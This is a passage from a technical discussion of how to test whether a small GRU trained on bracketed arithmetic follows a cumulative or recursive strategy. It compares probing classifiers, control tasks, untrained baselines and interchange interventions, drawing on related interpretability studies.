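The correlation falls as more brackets open. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculations, a network that stored everything the recursive strategy needs, but as separate items, would reach a correlation of at most 0.74 to 0.80 over all symbols of L9. The GRU reached 0.95, well above that limit, so it must have combined many of the signs with the numbers before the classifier received them. The same reasoning applies to the mode, because the cumulative mode is a product of the recursive strategy's signs, and a linear classifier can get the product of two signs right in at most three of the four possible cases.

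### When a linear classifier fails

A linear classifier can also miss a number that the network stores. Suppose one unit holds an outer value of 5 and a bracket subtotal of -1 at different scales, as 0.05 - 0.0001 = 0.0499. A linear classifier recovers the 5 almost perfectly from this unit but the -1 hardly at all, because the part that encodes the 5 is so much larger. A procedure that first rounds to the nearest hundredth can recover both.

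Small GRUs do learn codes of this kind. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) trained GRUs to memorise a sequence of symbols and reproduce it. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 hidden units, stored the symbols at different scales and learned no other solution. Networks with 128 units or more also learned a separate linear code for each position. The arithmetic GRU is smaller than any of these, but it never had to reproduce its input.

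If the GRU used the bracket subtotal, there are reasons to expect that it encoded it linearly. When ( 2 - 3 ) was a whole training expression, the network had to pass its value to a linear output unit. A network that reused the same routine inside longer expressions would probably produce the inner value in the same form. The gates also start from weighted sums of the hidden state, so a linear code would be easy to use at the next step. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) offers a more general theory, in which linear decodability follows from constraints in a network's architecture. But a GRU applies a non-linear function after each weighted sum, so it could also use a more complicated code.

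A simple check would be to apply the network's own output unit after every symbol instead of only the last. After the 3 in the example above, an output near -1 would suggest recursion, and an output near 6 would suggest a running total. The publications do not report this test, which requires no new classifier and so avoids the possibility that the classifier, rather than the network, computed the result.

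Another option is a more powerful classifier, but Hupkes and colleagues were wary of this because it may compute the variable itself. For the bracket subtotal, however, a purely cumulative memory limits what the classifier could compute. After ( a ± ( b, the best guess for b is half the running total, with the sign of the current mode. This guess correlates at 0.71 with the true value, and no classifier can do better without further information. A higher score at these symbols would show that the GRU stores more than the cumulative strategy needs, though the extra information might be leftover numerals. If even a powerful classifier stayed at or below the limit, the case against recursion would be much stronger.

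### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probing classifier may also score highly because it has learned the task itself instead of reading the result from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking for this with a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For part-of-speech tagging, each word gets one of 45 tags at random. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

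A linear probe on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The extra layer hardly helped with the real task but made the probe much better at memorising the random tags, which supports the Amsterdam researchers' choice of a linear classifier.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same tag in every sentence, although it can be a noun or a verb. The paper argues that the ideal solution is therefore pure memorisation and that the task looks nothing like language. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that it is less clear how to build controls for properties that do not belong to single words.

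The running total depends on everything read so far. Random labels for the 25 words would make a poor control because brackets and operators account for 24 of the 33 symbols in an L9 expression, so a classifier could do well by learning the labels of just four words. A better control would shuffle the values of the 21 numerals, so that 3 might count as -8 and 10 as 2, and compute a running total from the shuffled values, adding or subtracting each one as in the real total. This total would have the same structure and spread as the real one, but computing it would not have helped the GRU in training. If a classifier recovered both totals equally well, it would probably be adding up traces of individual numerals.

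*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to states in a sequence. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that a probe can exploit only the position. This would be useful for the mode, which is always plus after the first and last symbols, but less so for the running total, whose average is zero at every position. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the GRU's scores, because a classifier with 16 parameters cannot memorise thousands of expressions.

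A comparison with an untrained network is more important, because a network with random weights still carries information about its input that a probe can use. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe predicted part-of-speech tags with 96.3 per cent accuracy from an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors as input, and with 96.6 per cent accuracy from ELMo's second layer.

For the arithmetic task, the check would be to run the same expressions through a GRU with random weights and fit the same classifiers. The publications report no such baseline, but a rough estimate is possible. If a network remembered every symbol perfectly but combined none of them, the best linear prediction of the running total would use only the first numeral, because it is the only one whose sign is always plus. The correlation would be about 0.45 on L9. An untrained GRU also mixes symbols in non-linear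 ways, so it might do somewhat better, but it is unlikely to come near 0.95.

In the final chapter of her dissertation, Hupkes returns to the problem of classifiers that compute a variable themselves. She suggests comparing several hypotheses, as in the arithmetic study, rather than relying on one classifier's accuracy, and mentions Hewitt and Liang's control tasks in a footnote. Comparing hypotheses helps with problems that raise the cumulative and recursive scores alike, but not if one target is easier to decode from any network that remembers its input.

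### Another study of arithmetic networks

Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) did include untrained networks in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, which uses a very similar language. Its expressions combine the digits 0 to 9 with plus, minus and brackets, and the arithmetic is modulo 10, so only the remainder after division by 10 counts. They trained separate LSTMs, each with 128 hidden units, to predict the value of an expression, to predict the depth of its syntax tree, and to rewrite it with each operator in front of its operands.

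Chrupała and Alishahi then compared three ways of analysing the final hidden state. The first was a linear regression, used as a diagnostic model. The second, representational similarity analysis (RSA), measures whether pairs of expressions with similar hidden states also have similar values or depths. The third, RSA-regress, describes each expression by its similarity to 200 reference expressions, once using hidden states and once using the property of interest, and fits a linear regression from one description to the other. All scores in the table are correlations.

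| Network | Value: diagnostic | Value: RSA | Value: RSA-regress | Depth: diagnostic | Depth: RSA | Depth: RSA-regress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.01 | -0.01 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Trained on value | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Trained on depth | -0.03 | 0.01 | -0.03 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Trained to rewrite | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

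The diagnostic model recovered depth better from the untrained network than from the one trained on value, so a score of 0.80 for depth is not evidence of learning. The same problem may also apply to Hupkes's results on minus scopes, because the scope flag and the bracket count also depend on nesting, and an untrained GRU might do fairly well on them too.

The untrained network scored almost zero on the value, but this gives little support to the running total, because arithmetic modulo 10 makes such a score almost inevitable. If x and y are random digits, the last digit of x + y is equally likely to be any digit, whatever x is, so a linear model gains nothing from traces of the separate digits. The Amsterdam task uses ordinary sums, where such traces do help, up to the 0.45 calculated above.

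The network trained to rewrite expressions made almost no errors, so its hidden state must have contained all the digits and the structure, which together determine the value. Yet the diagnostic model's score for the value was 0.02. Rewriting did not require arithmetic, and the linear diagnostic model did not compute the value from the digits and structure. This fits the argument that good linear decoding of the running total is evidence that the GRU had already computed it, although arithmetic modulo 10 makes the contrast sharper than it would be with ordinary sums.

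The diagnostic model and RSA-regress mostly agreed. Plain RSA sometimes gave different results because it measures how much a property shapes the hidden state as a whole, not whether the property can be extracted from it. For instance, depth could be extracted from the network trained on value, but it had little influence on which hidden states were similar. Chrupała and Alishahi also warn against subtracting an untrained network's regression score from a trained network's, since the two may encode the same property in different ways. RSA could be applied to the arithmetic GRU after each symbol to show whether the running total or the bracket subtotal has more influence on which hidden states are similar.

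### Information that a network does not use

A network can encode a variable without using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these networks about as accurately as from networks trained on the same number of ordinary sentences. In one type of LSTM, the two accuracies were 82.8 and 82.9 per cent, where chance is 50.

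Much of this information came from word embeddings trained on an earlier task. With random initial embeddings, the accuracies dropped to about 63 and 64 per cent, still above chance and nearly equal. Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task using strings of letters, in which only the first letter mattered. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

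The objection is weaker for the arithmetic GRU for two reasons. Its embeddings were trained from scratch on the task, and with only 15 units it had little capacity to encode a variable it did not need. When Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of their LSTMs from 600 hidden units down to 10, the smaller ones did the task equally well but encoded less irrelevant information.

The running total is also relevant, because after the last symbol it is the answer that the output unit has to read. It is uncertain whether the network uses the total before then, by adding the next numeral to the old total or subtracting it. The network could instead store each numeral separately with its final sign and leave the addition to the output unit. A linear classifier would then add up the stored numbers in the same way and find a running total that the network had never computed.

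The network may instead store each numeral separately. If the hidden state contained only the total, a classifier could predict the first numeral from the state after the ninth with a correlation of only 1/3, so a much higher correlation would suggest separate storage. The GRU's success on L8 and L9 counts against separate storage of every numeral, because training never required it to store an eighth or ninth. Separate storage of only the latest few numerals would be easier to reconcile with that success.

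Belinkov's review traces the general problem to researchers training the probe after the network, with nothing connecting the probe's predictions to the network's own output. It cites Hupkes and colleagues as an example of taking good probing performance as a sign of how a network achieves its behavior.

Hupkes's wording became more cautious. The journal version says that high accuracy indicates the information is "indeed computed by the network". The dissertation repeats this in the arithmetic chapter, but its final chapter says only that the information is represented in the network's states. It adds that even with a very simple classifier, it may be difficult to tell whether the information has any causal effect on the network's behavior.

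Research from 2025 and 2026 has found the same gap in larger and newer networks:

- *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the model that represent the objects, but changing those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing them could flip the answer although probes recovered little about the count.
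- *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines recurrent networks that solve Sudoku puzzles, mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Many task variables were linearly decodable. Removing the directions that the probes had found did about as much damage as removing random directions, and far less than replacing the whole state.
- *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations down into many separate features and finds that a large share of those with high weight in a probe do not drive the model's behavior. A smaller set affected both the probe and the behavior.

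The recurrent puzzle solvers are the closest parallel to the GRU. They show that even when a linear probe successfully decodes a variable that is clearly relevant to the task, the probe's weights may not correspond to anything the network relies on.

Researchers still draw the stronger conclusion from decoding alone. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) analysed a Transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it tables generated by the formula z = a × b + c and found that linear probes could recover a × b from the middle layers. They took this as strong evidence of "systematic reasoning" that respects the order of operations, but left tests that change the activations to future work.

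There is a simpler explanation for Gupta and colleagues' result. The product equals the answer z minus the input c, so a linear probe can recover it from any layer that contains both, even if the model never computed the product as a separate step. They report that probes already decoded the answer well at layer 5, while the score for the product rose sharply at layer 6. The Amsterdam study was more careful in one respect, because it compared two explicit procedures instead of checking for a single expected value.

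### Other strategies with similar scores

The comparison covered only two procedures, and the better one could still be wrong. Hupkes lists this as a limitation of diagnostic classifiers, which can only test hypotheses that the researcher has already thought of.

Another candidate is a mixture of the two strategies. It keeps a separate subtotal for every open bracket, like the recursive strategy, but gives each numeral its final sign immediately, like the cumulative strategy. After the 3 in ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), it would store 5 for the outer bracket and +1 for the inner one, where the recursive strategy would store -1. The running total is the sum of these signed subtotals, so a linear classifier could recover it perfectly. But the same classifier would do badly on the ordinary bracket subtotal, which often has the opposite sign to the stored one.

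The table compares the GRU's scores on L9 with the scores a linear classifier could achieve if the hidden state held exactly what each strategy stores. The strategies' scores are calculations based on the same assumptions as before.

| Contents of the hidden state | Running total | Bracket subtotal |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, as reported | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Cumulative strategy | 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| Recursive strategy, with signs and numbers stored separately | at most 0.74 to 0.80 | 1.00 |
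| Signed subtotals | 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.55 |

The signed subtotals match the published scores slightly better than the cumulative strategy does, but this is weak evidence that the GRU uses them. They require as much memory as the recursive strategy, for no obvious benefit, and traces of recent numerals could raise the score for the bracket subtotal in a cumulative network too. Still, the match means that the low score for the bracket subtotal is evidence against only the form of recursion that uses unsigned values. Fitting a classifier to the signed subtotal would be an easy test of the mixture. The running total alone would give a score of 0.70 to 0.74 on that target, so only a clearly higher score would support the mixture.

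The correlation can also be high when the arithmetic is wrong. Suppose a network's running total loses 3 per cent of its value at every symbol, and a new numeral arrives every three or four symbols. By the ninth numeral, the first would count for less than half as much as the latest, yet the correlation between this faulty total and the correct one would still be about 0.96.

This bears on what Hupkes and colleagues mean by writing that the GRU's strategy "roughly approximates" the cumulative one. They say their hypotheses concern the algorithmic level, a term from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out those steps. The recursive and cumulative strategies solve the same problem, so they differ only at the middle level, the algorithmic one.

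A claim at that level is about steps as well as stored values. To follow the cumulative strategy even roughly, the GRU would have to compute each new total from the previous total, the mode and the next numeral. The classifiers were fitted to one hidden state at a time, so they measure whether the right values are present, not how the network gets from one to the next. "Roughly approximates" fairly describes the values on most expressions, but it remains a hypothesis about the steps, and the gradual changes in the decoded total already suggest that the network's steps differ at least somewhat from the strategy's.

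In the dissertation's final chapter, Hupkes writes more specifically that the networks take a "cumulative shortcut", counting embedded minus signs without needing an elaborate stack. Counting alone would not be enough, because the network also has to restore the right sign when a bracket closes.

Hupkes recommends following up a diagnostic classifier with a different kind of technique. If the classifier identifies particular units, researchers can switch them off and see whether the network's behavior changes. They can also intervene on the hidden state during processing, which Hupkes considers a powerful way to confirm that the information a classifier extracts affects the network's behavior.

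## Testing the strategies by changing the hidden state

A researcher can find out what role a stored number plays by changing it partway through an expression and letting the network read the rest. Raising the running total always raises the answer by the same amount. Raising a bracket subtotal lowers the answer if the bracket has a minus sign in front of it. Unlike decoding, which only tests whether a number is present, this intervention tests whether the network uses it.

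The published accounts of the arithmetic experiments, including Hupkes's dissertation, report no interventions on the networks. But researchers have intervened on other recurrent networks and on a language model that adds numbers.

### Two edits to one expression

After the 3 in ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), the running total is 6 and the bracket subtotal is -1. Suppose that a researcher raises the decoded number by 2 at this point and the network then reads the remaining five symbols:

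```
running total       6 + 2 = 8     8 - 7 = 1
bracket subtotal   -1 + 2 = 1     1 + 7 = 8     5 - 8 = -3
```

The unedited answer is -1. The edit raises it to 1 if the number is a running total and lowers it to -3 if the number is a bracket subtotal. The direction of the change matters more than its exact size, because a network that loses a little of its total at every symbol might end at 0.8 instead of 1, but not at -3.

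The test only works where the current bracket as a whole counts negatively. With random operators, this is true at about a third of the symbols in L9. The test never works in left-branching expressions, because the two numbers are the same there.

The weights w of the diagnostic classifier suggest how to make the edit. The smallest change to the hidden state h that raises the classifier's prediction by 2 is:

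```
h' = h + 2w / (w · w)
```

This edit can have side effects. Suppose one unit holds the total plus the mode, t + m, and another holds m alone. The classifier recovers t by subtracting the second unit from the first, so to raise the total by 2, the formula adds 1 to the first unit and subtracts 1 from the second. This also lowers the mode by 1. Adding 2 to the first unit would have changed only the total.

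A second test sets the mode to plus just before the 7. A network with the cumulative strategy then adds the 7 instead of subtracting it and gets 13. The recursive mode is already plus at this point, so the edit changes nothing and the answer stays at -1. If the edit reversed the minus that a recursive network has stored for the whole bracket, the answer would be 11. (Reversing the recursive mode from plus to minus would also give 13, so it is important to know which way the edit went.)

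The mode test is demanding because the size of the effect depends on a numeral that the network has not yet read. If x replaces the 7, the edit should change the answer by 2x, which a crude disturbance of the hidden state is unlikely to do. The effect should also stop when the bracket closes. In ( 5 - ( ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) + 4 ) ), which equals -5, the same edit should give 6 + 7 - 4 = 9. An answer of 17 would mean that the network had not returned to subtracting when it reached the 4. The single unit that predicts minus scopes would be easy to edit in a similar way.

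### Exchanging values between expressions

In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, a researcher takes the new value from another expression instead of adding a fixed amount. The network first reads a source expression, and the researcher records the part of the hidden state that supposedly carries the variable. The network then reads a base expression up to a chosen point, where the researcher replaces the same part of its state with the recorded one. The network finishes the base expression, and the researcher compares its answer with the one the symbolic procedure gives after the same replacement. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that this method uses only values that the variables take on actual inputs.

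For the arithmetic task, the base could be ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ) and the source ( 10 + ( ( 1 - 6 ) + 2 ) ), with the exchange right after the third numeral. The table shows the predicted answers and includes the signed subtotal, in which every numeral already has its final sign.

| Exchanged part | Value in base | Value in source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | -1 |
| Running total | 6 | 5 | 5 - 7 = -2 |
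| Bracket subtotal | -1 | -5 | 5 - ( -5 + 7 ) = 3 |
| Signed subtotal of the current bracket | 1 | -5 | 5 - 5 - 7 = -7 |
| Whole hidden state | | | 10 + ( -5 + 7 ) = 12 |

The exchange can distinguish the running total from the signed subtotal, whereas raising a number by 2 cannot, because the answer rises by 2 in both cases. The source has to be chosen carefully, because if it had a minus after the 10, as the base does after the 5, exchanging the whole hidden state would give the same answer as exchanging only the running total.

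The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction, which defines when a network implements an algorithm. It treats both as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, state the condition as an equation:

```
τ( M_i(b) ) = M*_ω(i)( δ(b) )
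```

M is the network, M* the algorithm, b an input and i an intervention on the network. The functions δ, ω and τ translate inputs, interventions and the resulting values into the terms of the algorithm. The equation holds if changing the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm.

Real networks rarely satisfy this exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of exchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For example, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests for the carry in two-digit addition. In 57 + 66 = 123, the units produce a carry of 1, and replacing it with a carry of 0 from another problem should give 113. The arithmetic GRU outputs a decimal number that is slightly off even without an edit, so its score would need to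 allow a margin of error.

Distributed alignment search looks for the part of the hidden state to exchange. It rotates the state into new coordinates, exchanges the first few of them, and adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed, and the final score comes from new pairs of inputs. The method would be useful for the bracket subtotal because the diagnostic classifier recovered the subtotal poorly, so an edit based on that classifier could fail even if the network used the subtotal.

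### Correcting verbs in a language model

In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues from the Amsterdam group, including Hupkes and Zuidema, used diagnostic classifiers to change a network's behaviour in a language task rather than in arithmetic. They studied how an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the dog chases" rather than "the dog chase". The test set contained 41 English sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, and nine nonsense versions of each. The model was right if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

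The classifiers had shown that when the model chose the wrong verb, its information about singular and plural was often already faulty at the subject. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore paused the model right after the subject and used four classifiers, one for the hidden state and one for the memory cell of each layer, to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. They then changed the activations slightly to bring these predictions closer to the correct label, and let the model process the rest of the sentence. The sentence counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

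| Sentences | Correct without the edit | Correct with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 41 original | 78.1% (32) | 85.4% (35) |
| 369 nonsense | 70.7% (261) | 75.6% (279) |

On the original sentences, this increase is three more correct answers, though Giulianelli and colleagues describe it as large. Most of the evidence comes from the nonsense sentences.

The edit had few side effects. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the score of the wrong form "suggest" dropped from -5.70 to -6.44, while the scores of the other words changed by less than 0.1. The effect also lasted, as classifiers for later words became more accurate, even those for the gates, which the researchers had not edited directly.

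These results are good evidence that the model uses the information the classifiers found. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to equally large edits in random directions, or to edits towards the wrong label, but the paper reports neither. The experiment also does not distinguish between procedures, because any procedure for choosing the verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. The same technique would suit the arithmetic GRU's mode, which also has just two values.

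### One count or two

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used interchange interventions to compare two explicit procedures in GRUs and LSTMs. This is close to the test that is missing for the arithmetic networks. Their networks read 1 to 20 items and then a trigger symbol, after which they had to produce one response symbol per item and stop. One procedure keeps a single count, which goes up during the items and down during the responses. The other keeps two counts and stops when they are equal.

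When items and responses were different symbols, swapping the single count gave the predicted output more often than swapping either of the two separate counts. The networks had therefore learned something close to the single count, which resembles a running total. When items and responses were the same symbol, neither procedure fitted the GRUs well.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland then allowed any reversible linear transformation, instead of only rotations, which keep the variables in perpendicular directions. The same GRUs now matched both procedures in more than 95 per cent of exchanges, because the single count is the difference between the two separate counts and a linear transformation can compute it from them. The broader search did not fit every procedure, since a third reached only 72.2 per cent in the GRUs for the first task and 89.4 per cent in those for the second.

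The same ambiguity could arise in the arithmetic task. Because the signed subtotals add up to the running total, a network that stored them would also pass a test for the running total. The results would support the cumulative strategy only if the network passed that test and failed the one for the signed subtotal. Ordinary bracket subtotals are less of a problem, because no single linear transformation can turn them into the running total for both signs. The exchanges can therefore still distinguish the two main strategies, as long as they include pairs of expressions with different signs.

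Several other results from the counting study would help in planning a test of the arithmetic GRU:

- In an LSTM with 20 hidden units, two units followed the count closely, but exchanging both gave the predicted output in only 39.9 per cent of cases. A unit that looks like a counter in a plot may thus be only part of the mechanism.
- GRUs with larger hidden states tended to match the single count better. Grant, Goodman and McClelland suggest that more dimensions make it likelier that variables lie in perpendicular directions. With just 15 units, the arithmetic GRU might get a mediocre score even if it followed the cumulative strategy.
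- Exchanges failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, so a fair test should include exchanges between similar totals.

GRUs also suit such tests better than Transformers do. When the researchers replaced the latest hidden state in two-layer Transformers, about 96 per cent of the outputs continued as if the state had not changed, because a Transformer can access the earlier symbols and count again. A GRU has no such access, so it cannot undo an edit in this way.

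### GPT-2 small adding three numbers

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a Transformer language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes. They then tested whether each layer stores one of the numbers separately, the sum of two of them, or the full sum.

In one of their examples, the base is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source is 3 + 9 + 7. If a layer stores X + Y, replacing the base's 6 with the source's 11 should change the answer from 14 to 11 + 8 = 19. For each hypothesis and layer, distributed alignment search looked for a suitable part of the state with up to 256 dimensions. The paper shows most scores only in a chart, but describes this pattern:

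| Layers | Result of the exchanges |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Exchanging X, Y or Z separately works well |
| Between 4 and 11 | X + Y and Z fit better than the other partial hypotheses, but none fits completely |
| 11 | Only the full sum works |

Testing for the full sum gave perfect accuracy at every layer, even before the model had added anything. This result is uninformative, because exchanging everything that affects the answer always transfers the answer. Exchanging the running total after the last numeral of a bracketed expression would also reveal little, because by then the total is the final answer.

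The partial fits in the middle layers are hard to interpret, because if 70 per cent of exchanges work, the hypothesis could be mostly right or quite misleading. Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine hypotheses, so that one describes the network on some inputs and another on the rest. Their algorithm first records which exchanges succeed for each pair of inputs. It then finds the hypothesis that covers the most inputs at a required accuracy, assigns those inputs to it, and repeats this with the remaining inputs. It assigns any inputs left at the end to the full sum, which does not explain the intermediate steps.

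At layer 7, combinations of hypotheses covered more inputs than single hypotheses when the required accuracy was between 90 and 100 per cent, but there was no difference at 80 per cent. Some of this gain is automatic, because the algorithm starts with the best single hypothesis and can only add to it. The algorithm also forms the groups based on which exchanges succeed, so a group may not reflect a real difference in how the network works.

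Combining hypotheses could still be useful for the arithmetic GRU, which may keep a good running total on most expressions and do something else on long right-branching ones. Dividing the expressions by branching before running any exchanges would be more convincing.

The sums have no brackets or minus signs, but a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates logical formulas such as not ( not X and Y ), more closely resembles the choice between the recursive and cumulative strategies. The model could evaluate the bracket first and then negate the result, which resembles the recursive strategy. Or it could move the outer negation inside the bracket and compute X or not Y, similar to how the cumulative strategy applies an outer minus to each numeral.

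At layer 10, no single hypothesis in the reported comparisons covered more than half of the 64 possible inputs with perfect accuracy. A combination that included the inner value of X, before the outer negation, covered 75 per cent. Another, which included the value of X after the outer negation had moved inside, covered 88 per cent. This is weak evidence for the second method, because the two values of X are identical for the half of the inputs that have no outer negation, and because the algorithm again chose the groups afterwards.

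### States the network never visits

An edit can put a network in a hidden state that it would never reach by itself, and its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that fill a circle. If the radius is 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. They also found that three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, moved the states of real networks away from their normal range.

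An unusual hidden state does no harm if the rest of the network ignores the difference, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. In a small example by Grant, Han and colleagues, an edit switches the network's decision from class B to class A, as intended. For one of the two class B inputs, however, the switch happens only because of a unit that is inactive on every ordinary input. The output matches the hypothesis, even though the network never reaches class A that way on ordinary inputs.

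The arithmetic GRU's activations always lie between -1 and 1, so an edit that pushes one beyond this range is suspect. We can also compare the edited state with states the network reaches when it reads real expressions. For example, after ( 7 - ( ( 2 - 3, the running total is 8 and all the signs are the same as in the worked example. If raising the running total from 6 to 8 produces a state far from this one and from all others with the same total and signs, the result of the edit is weak evidence about the network's strategy.

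Grant, Han and colleagues build a similar comparison into the search by adding a penalty that draws each edited state towards the average of ordinary states with the same values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to the normal range without reducing accuracy. They warn that the penalty reduces the risk of activating silent parts but does not remove it. The behavioural test on right-branching expressions with only plus signs avoids this risk because it does not change the hidden state.

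### When several algorithms pass

The more flexible the search for a variable is, the less a successful exchange proves. According to Grant, Han and colleagues, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) concludes that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful search using non-linear transformations can match any algorithm to a network.

For example, a GRU might use only the running total while its hidden state still contains faint traces of all the numerals and signs. A very flexible transformation could compute the bracket subtotal from these traces, replace it, and convert the result into the hidden state of another expression with the right values. The network would then give the answer that the recursive strategy predicts, even though the transformation, rather than the network, had computed the subtotal.

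Rotations are much less powerful, so a success with a rotation is stronger evidence. But a failure is ambiguous, because small GRUs can store information in non-linear form. Testing both strategies with the same restrictions at least makes the comparison fair.

Several explanations may pass even strict tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) concludes that the usual criteria for explaining a network's inner workings do not guarantee a single explanation. In its experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which two equally small explanations are mirror images of each other, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them.

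This is a smaller problem for the arithmetic GRU, because the procedures being compared predict opposite changes. If raising the decoded running total by 2 consistently raised the answer by about 2, including inside minus scopes, and the edited states looked ordinary, the decoded number could not be an unsigned bracket subtotal. The test might not show whether the network keeps one total or several signed ones.
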